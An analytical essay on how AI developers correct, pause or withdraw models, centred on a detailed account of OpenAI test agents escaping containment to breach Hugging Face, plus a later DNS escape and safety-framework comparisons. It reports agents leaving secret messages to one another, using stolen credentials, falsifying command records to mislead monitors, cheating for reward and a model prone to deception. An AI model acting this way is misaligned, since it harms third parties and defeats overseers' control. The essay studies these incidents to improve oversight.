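OpenAI had finished releasing the GPT-4o update by Friday, and after two days of watching how people used the model, it was clear that something was wrong. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a Tuesday post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow.

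OpenAI sensibly made the quick, partial correction first and the slower, more complete one second. It also didn't have to understand the fault before acting. On Tuesday, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and by Friday it had a fuller explanation involving several changes. The rollback would have worked equally well under either explanation.

It is hard to tell how well the rollback worked, because OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after it. OpenAI said the old version gave more balanced responses, but earlier discussions among its staff suggest that this version was also sycophantic to some degree. Users also lost any improvements the update had made.

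OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to:

- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics look good;
- add tests for sycophancy and improve its other evaluations and user trials;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

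The first promise addresses the decision that went wrong. But OpenAI did not say how strong testers' doubts must be to stop a release, so managers could again have to weigh such doubts against good numbers.

A rollback fails if the earlier version has the same fault, which is likely when a developer builds successive models in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a test, but an early version of Opus 4.6, the model before it, had already broken into another organisation in January, so going back one version would not have been safe. In the invented case of the hijacked requests, the company refuses to put any earlier model back into service until it has tested that model for the same behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest also withdrawing earlier versions when it is unclear whether they are safe.

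### Retraining

Retraining changes the model itself, so it can correct faults that new instructions and filters only hide. For example, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, a model was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Telling the model not to cheat doesn't undo the effect of that reward. A lasting repair requires the developer to fix the exercise and retrain the model.

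Retraining a deployed model is slow, and its results are uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers but does not directly remove its ability to give them. They also warn that a repair can cause new problems, so the developer has to test much more than the behaviour it set out to fix. GPT-4o, for example, became sycophantic through retraining that was meant to improve it.

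A newer model may be safer than the one it replaces and still not be safe enough. Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, but it still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. That is far too many for a system that can reach the internet, so the developer would still have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

### Customers need a fallback

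Any of these corrections can break products others have built on the model. Even lowering the limit on how much text the model can handle will make some customers' software fail. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer should contact these customers first when it makes a correction.

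A developer that has promised 99.9 per cent availability can interrupt its service for only about 43 minutes a month, and a contractual penalty for exceeding that limit gives it a reason to restore a dangerous model early. The paper therefore recommends that contracts exempt safety corrections from the availability promise. It also recommends that they require customers to maintain a fallback, though it notes that some will ignore this or build one that does not work. A developer could test these fallbacks by arranging a short practice outage with its most important customers.

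### Models beyond the developer's control

A developer can correct only the copies of a model that it controls. Once it publishes the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can publish a better version and ask websites to remove the old one, but people who already have a copy can keep using it. The developer also can't correct a copy made from stolen weights.

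Sharing the weights with a business partner is less drastic, because a contract can require the partner to apply every correction. O'Brien and colleagues observe that most large-scale use of AI takes place on big computing clusters owned by cloud companies, so these companies could also trace a dangerous model and switch it off. This would not stop someone who runs a small model on their own hardware, and tracing an incident to a particular customer may take forensic work.

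A released model can also reduce the safety margin of other companies' systems. In the paper's hypothetical case of a complete shutdown, attackers use one company's leaked model to find ways past the filters on another company's more capable model. The second company has to withdraw its model even though it still has full control of it.

A developer that releases a model's weights can make almost no corrections afterward. It therefore needs a wider safety margin at release than if it kept the model on its own servers, including enough to cover improvements that other people will make later.

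## How did OpenAI respond when its agents broke into Hugging Face?

A developer can lose control of a model even without releasing its weights. OpenAI was testing two models internally when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It had turned off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full hacking ability. One was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a commercial product, but customers' copies had filters that the tested copies lacked. Safety therefore depended on keeping the agents inside the test environment, and that margin of containment failed.

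OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and used other people's leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face, where they copied private data and code. The research model led the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

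### Three warnings before the breach

The behaviour began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent that needed online files to fill in a spreadsheet tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but by May 26 other agents had reached the internet through the same service and were leaving messages for one another there. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told.

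A limiting condition like those at nuclear plants would have required the team to stop every run that relied on the same network isolation until someone closed the gap.

Letting the runs continue also made the models' behavior worse. OpenAI later concluded that training had made the model that led the attack more likely to use improvised channels. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, suspected in August that this was the key to what went wrong. The critic in OODA Loop's *What Happened* objects that the models learned to share hacking tips during training, when OpenAI could not use a hacking test as an excuse.

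On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had made themselves administrators of the service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until July 5.

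OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the hacking did not look alarming because it happened during a hacking test. Under the nuclear standard of reasonable assurance, the on-call staff would have had to show that the agents could get no further, which they could not have done because the agents had already gotten further.

The agents then used the service so heavily that it went down late on July 4. When responders discovered the next day that agents had taken it over, they took it offline. They saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses closed. OpenAI reported the flaw to the manufacturer on July 6. The containment was competent, but the leaders in charge did not realise that the agents had been cooperating, although one team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it again in June. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests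 on July 7.

A stricter rule would have required staff, before that restart, to find out from the saved storage what the agents had been doing and to attack the rebuilt service themselves. Closing the known routes could not show that there were no others. Three attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed on July 6, but one succeeded shortly after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

### From the breach to the shutdown

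The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11, a little over three days after regaining internet access. Nobody at OpenAI knew about it at the time. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it had ended, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

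Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. It blamed an autonomous AI agent and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A developer that hears of an attack by an unidentified AI agent should also check its own agents. Anthropic began checking its own within two days of OpenAI's disclosure.

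OpenAI's tests were still running on July 19, when a security tool flagged unusual activity in the package service. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, by which time the agents had gone much deeper into OpenAI's own research systems:

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in a cloud store |
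| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine that runs the package service |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account for itself |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If that rule had applied, and the alert had reached responders at once, they would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

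OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's network access. It announced its role on July 21.

Stopping the model itself took longer. Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down a version it had missed. A stricter rule would have required OpenAI to stop the whole family on July 20, but a company can follow such a rule only if it knows where every copy is running and can halt them together. OpenAI is now building tools to find and stop tests by type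 of agent or task.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation where Greenblatt works, to study the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

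The reviewers also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, because they feared it would detect their cheating. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that worried the agents. The usual explanation had been that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main reason to break in.

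OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Those dates excluded the team's sighting in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The review's terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why people at OpenAI had let them continue.

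OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

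A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, and wanted the law to require this if companies refuse. The criticism of the scope is fair, because OpenAI chose which of its own decisions the reviewers could assess. But the reviewers received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI was still investigating, far more than METR's reviewers had when they assessed Anthropic's risk report.

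Forlini also points out that OpenAI's technical report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference. The missing messages matter less than the missing prompt, because OpenAI quoted several of them the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The prompt would show whether OpenAI had told the agents what was out of bounds, and OpenAI's later experiments suggest that changing the instructions and software around the models can cut such break-ins a hundredfold.

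OpenAI's most important omission is an explanation of its staff's decisions in May and June. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". It has admitted weaknesses in how it escalated the warnings and says it is still reviewing them.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. It was still developing the details in August, but it said that the protocol would set levels of severity and define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they must respond at each level. It would also specify which teams take part and who can decide to:

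- pause or end the activity;
- isolate systems;
- notify the people affected;
- approve a restart.

A monitor that detects something worrying should alert staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaking through a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

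The monitoring requirement covers evaluations and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It applies whenever the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, its next major model, after deciding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it.

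Under the rule, responders must stop a run unless they have evidence that it is safe, whereas the on-call staff on June 27 required evidence of danger before stopping one. This is stricter than the thresholds in the earlier decision example, where a developer would keep a restricted product running at a 10 per cent chance of a shortfall. The stricter standard is reasonable for a test, because pausing a test delays research but doesn't take a service away from customers.

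Up to an hour can still pass between the detection of a problem and the pause. On July 11, the agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face within three minutes of uploading a malicious file, and shared stolen credentials on the message board within another 26 minutes. People cannot stop a single step that fast, but they could have interrupted the attack, which took days. OpenAI is therefore working on automatic shutdown, starting with tests for which nobody responds to the alert.

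### Would the new monitoring have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, and they were online for three days before they extracted anything from Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind, so part of the solution was to switch them on for these tests.

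However, OpenAI tested the monitoring on an attack it had already studied. It acknowledges that, for its review of old records, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at detecting the behaviour in this incident. It does not give the monitor's false-alarm rate or say exactly when the page would have gone out. A page sent 25 hours before the breach would count as "more than a day", but the agents would already have been online for more than two days by then. METR and Redwood did not check the claim.

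The agents' attempts to falsify records are another reason for caution. The reviewers found that agents had made one command look like another in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Greenblatt notes that the cases they saw were tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both accounts can be right only if the monitors read different records from those the reviewers read, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases.

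Even with an early alert, the new monitoring would have helped in July only if the people it paged had acted. The June 27 alert reached people who worked out that the agents were misusing the service, but they still advised against stopping the run.

### The pause in August

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. The company said it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk policy.

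Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products during the pause. OpenAI had also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and it was reviewing each project before letting it resume. On August 18, many projects were still waiting for upgraded environments. In effect, OpenAI restricted its research according to which environments it could secure, which is reasonable as long as it has correctly identified the safe ones.

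The largest planned training run remained on hold. On August 26, OpenAI wrote that it was using smaller experiments to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, as it later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). The August 26 post described the kinds of evidence OpenAI wanted but not what results would be good enough, so outsiders could not tell from the post whether the restart met a standard OpenAI had set beforehand.

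### The alert that failed to stop a run

On September 20, another agent reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. The agent was in training and had to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question, the agent sent 18 more, including four that asked how to get further access to the web.

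Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI's monitoring caught a new escape in real time, which is better evidence that it works than any replay of the July attack. But the response took five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so it may not have applied, though after July it is hard to see why OpenAI would rate an agent's escape to the internet as less severe. Staff were also unsure and did not pause, even though the company had told them a month earlier to pause in that situation.

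In its safety case for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. This response was much broader than the one in August, when an agent had done little more than question a chatbot. It was the right response because other runs relied on the same network controls.

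### How the second pause ended

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They also found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated.

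OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it also barred internet access for training its most advanced models. If OpenAI had closed only the DNS gap, other routes would still have been open when it restarted, as they were when it restarted on July 7.

The exercise does not prove that the environments are now sealed. According to The Tribune, OpenAI said only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There may still be difficult ways to get online, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. In either case, containment would again depend on people or software stopping the run in time.

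The monitors have had weaknesses too. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outside reviewers could test the monitoring and the shutdown together by staging an escape in a live training run, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long it takes to stop.

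## What have developers promised, and will competition let them keep it?

OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Like most leading developers, it already had a broader policy on catastrophic risks, usually called a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development.

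These conditions mainly apply before a release, when a model has become dangerous and its safeguards are not ready. A company that finds a safety flaw in a product people already use is in a harder position, because stopping would cut its existing revenue. Whether it stops depends on how firmly it worded its promises and how much it would lose to competitors.

### What the frameworks promise

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

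| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A Risk Report is due, or a new model poses significantly more risk than those already analysed | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability |
| What the company must do | Explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and delay models in two situations that depend on competitors | Have strong safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical |
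| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a staff safety group |
| Who can overrule them | The board and an outside trust must approve if the decision relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | The board |
| What outsiders learn | A public report with redactions, which outsiders review in some cases | Test results and the reasons for a release, with redactions |

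Neither set of triggers fits a margin shortfall well. A failed filter doesn't make the model more capable, so a rule that depends on capability may not prompt anyone to act. The closest commitment in Anthropic's policy is to keep its safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or report the change, generally in a later report. Since the reports come out every three to six months, the public could wait half a year to learn that a safeguard had failed, unless a law required Anthropic to disclose it sooner.

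OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, is closer to what a deployed system needs. It has sections on detecting critical safety incidents, responding to them and reporting them externally. OpenAI is also replacing its older policy. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the rewrite came after Astra approached the critical level of hacking ability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company now contains and monitors models from training to release. OpenAI has also built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but someone still has to give that order.

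METR's comparison covers the other large developers' commitments as of December 2025. Google DeepMind had conditions for halting both deployment and development, tied to its "critical capability levels". Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, and it said it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures.

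Anthropic's decision-making procedures are unusually detailed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approves development and deployment decisions. Employees can report violations of the policy anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public.

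Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer decide together and inform the board afterwards. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors, only when they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose risks. Requiring a second opinion here is sensible, because when a product is making money, it is easy to believe that rivals are worse.

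### How firm are the promises?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice any of the twelve had on each criterion:

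| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. For example, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

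Under one of the study's criteria, a framework should set a measurable safeguard standard for each level of danger and commit the company to pausing development or deployment for as long as it cannot meet that standard. For example, if a model can help a novice build a weapon, its filter might have to withstand 200 hours of skilled attack.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and often left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. This helps explain how nine policies could contain conditions for halting deployment and still score badly. METR counted whether the conditions existed, and many of them allowed the company to continue deployment.

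The scores measure written commitments, not conduct, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could score well by copying its rivals' best paragraphs. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study is still useful for predicting what a company will do under pressure, because a manager who wants to keep a product running will look for wording that allows it.

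The law may even encourage vague wording. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company could reduce its risk of a fine by promising only to consider pausing, which is almost impossible to violate, instead of promising to pause within an hour.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

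Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was one of the firmest in the industry. In 2025, the company described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic reasoned that public safety depends on all developers together. If a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

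The policy now commits Anthropic to delay models for safety in only two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that its catastrophic risks are contained. Anthropic must then match their standard.

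Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped to double the pace of progress. The company may be near the second threshold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a METR estimate from November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, largely because of AI. But the threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, so the estimate doesn't show whether a model has crossed it.

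Neither situation resembles the current market, where several developers are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic would therefore have no firm commitment to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but other companies received low scores for that kind of wording.

Critics of this approach make two main arguments. Stelling and colleagues had warned that if companies measure their risk against their competitors', standards could weaken across the industry. Each company can point to another that is slightly worse, and the average standard can fall for years without any of them breaking a promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes that Anthropic must stay in front to do good. He argues that its race to build better models pushes others to race too, and that a company can set an example from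 second place.

Anthropic's reasoning is strongest for a long halt to developing new models, which could put a company permanently behind. It is much weaker for a system already in use, because a company that restricts one product for two weeks keeps its researchers, its other models and its influence. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise for systems in use and made only its promises about development depend on what rivals do.

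Other companies have given themselves similar flexibility. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Why each company waits for the others

Suppose two developers sell products with the same weakness, and each must decide whether to suspend its product for six weeks. The following numbers are invented. If both suspend, each loses 1 unit of revenue. If only one suspends, it loses 5 units because customers leave, and its rival gains 3. A developer that keeps selling also expects to lose 2 units from accidents, through compensation and lost trust.

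| One developer's result | Rival suspends | Rival keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | −1 | −5 |
| Keep selling | +1 | −2 |

Each developer does better by selling, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep selling and lose 2 each, though they would have lost only 1 each if both had suspended. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public does worse still, because the loss of 2 includes only the harm that a developer pays for.

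The outcome changes if accidents cost the developer more. If that cost is above 5, the developer should suspend even if its rival keeps selling. Between 4 and 5, it should suspend if it can rely on its rival to do the same. Below 4, it would gain by breaking an agreement to suspend, so the agreement would need a way to punish cheating.

Developers also compete for staff, which can work in the opposite direction. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the same practices.

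The August pause is also evidence against the strongest form of the competition argument, that no company ever pauses alone. Axios reports that four days before the pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI paused anyway, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pause was short and partial, so we can infer little from it about whether a company would accept a large loss.

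### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

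This was a sacrifice, since OpenAI had paid to develop the model and gave up the revenue from releasing it. But the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the original release would have come.

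The replacement, GPT-6.2, seems to have corrected some of the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's safety report on the new model, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That is an improvement if GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessors. However, GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Its test scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the older model's.

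### Anthropic's autumn delays

As it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, for more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and its own intellectual property from theft. It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

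Amodei (2026) gave a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough. This is probably the same delay mentioned in the filing, since both concern the next base model and the protection of its weights.

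Anthropic used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it tested them.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay. By his account, Anthropic was raising the margin it required instead of repairing one that had failed. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Unless it had expected about that many, its defences were weaker than it had believed. Amodei described the number as typical of what AI tools are now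 finding across the industry.

Six weeks is a substantial delay in this market. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If rivals kept going, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Investors did not obviously punish the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 10 per cent on the day the essay came out, although they had fallen below their offering price the week before and other factors may have caused the rise. One day's trading is also a poor guide to what would happen if a long delay let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

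The company also announced that it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve the next generation, if that model advances the frontier. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety and security research once they have found it safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before they use it to help build its successor.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. If a developer finishes a leading model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model from being used to develop its successor for about an eighth of that time, and a 60- to 90-day wait for half to three-quarters of it. Anthropic has adopted the shorter wait, which slows it little when it acts alone, and is asking governments to impose the longer one on everyone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*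 notes that the company presents its own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted real costs, but only for weeks and while they continued to sell other models. Anthropic announced new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, in the middle of its training delay. More importantly, neither company voluntarily withdrew a product that customers were already paying for. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, but under a government order that it opposed. So these cases are fairly good evidence that a developer will hold back a new model, but very weak evidence that it will switch off a profitable one.

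### What could make the promises hold

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, Amodei blamed commercial incentives for the risk of a race to the bottom. He and others have proposed several ways to change those incentives.

One option is to place outside evaluators inside each company with much the same access as employees. Diario TI compares this to bank supervision. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. Such evaluators could tell each company, and the public, whether the others were keeping their promises. Without that information, it would be almost impossible for Anthropic to apply the commitments that depend on what its competitors do. But if evaluators can only report a failing safeguard, someone else still has to act on the report, and OpenAI's staff did not act after the warnings in May and June.

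Companies could also agree to stop together, which would suit a weakness that several of them share. KTVU reports that a Meta model broke into another company in August after a configuration error in tests run by Irregular, which had also supplied Anthropic's faulty test environments. Developers that use the same supplier could agree that if one of them has a serious fault, all of them will halt similar tests. Each would lose a few days of research, so none would fall behind the others.

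A joint halt to building more capable models is much harder, because companies would be more tempted to cheat and are not all in one country. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe, which a few weeks' delay at one company cannot settle.

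The White House accord, which Anthropic and five other technology companies signed in September, is less demanding. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. Those controls could help a company notice a shortfall, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face little more than embarrassment. In the example of the two developers, embarrassment would have to double the loss from accidents from 2 to 4 before either would even match its rival's suspension.

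Liability makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a company should remain liable for damage caused by its lack of care even if it has followed every AI regulation. That would give companies a reason to do more than the regulations require.

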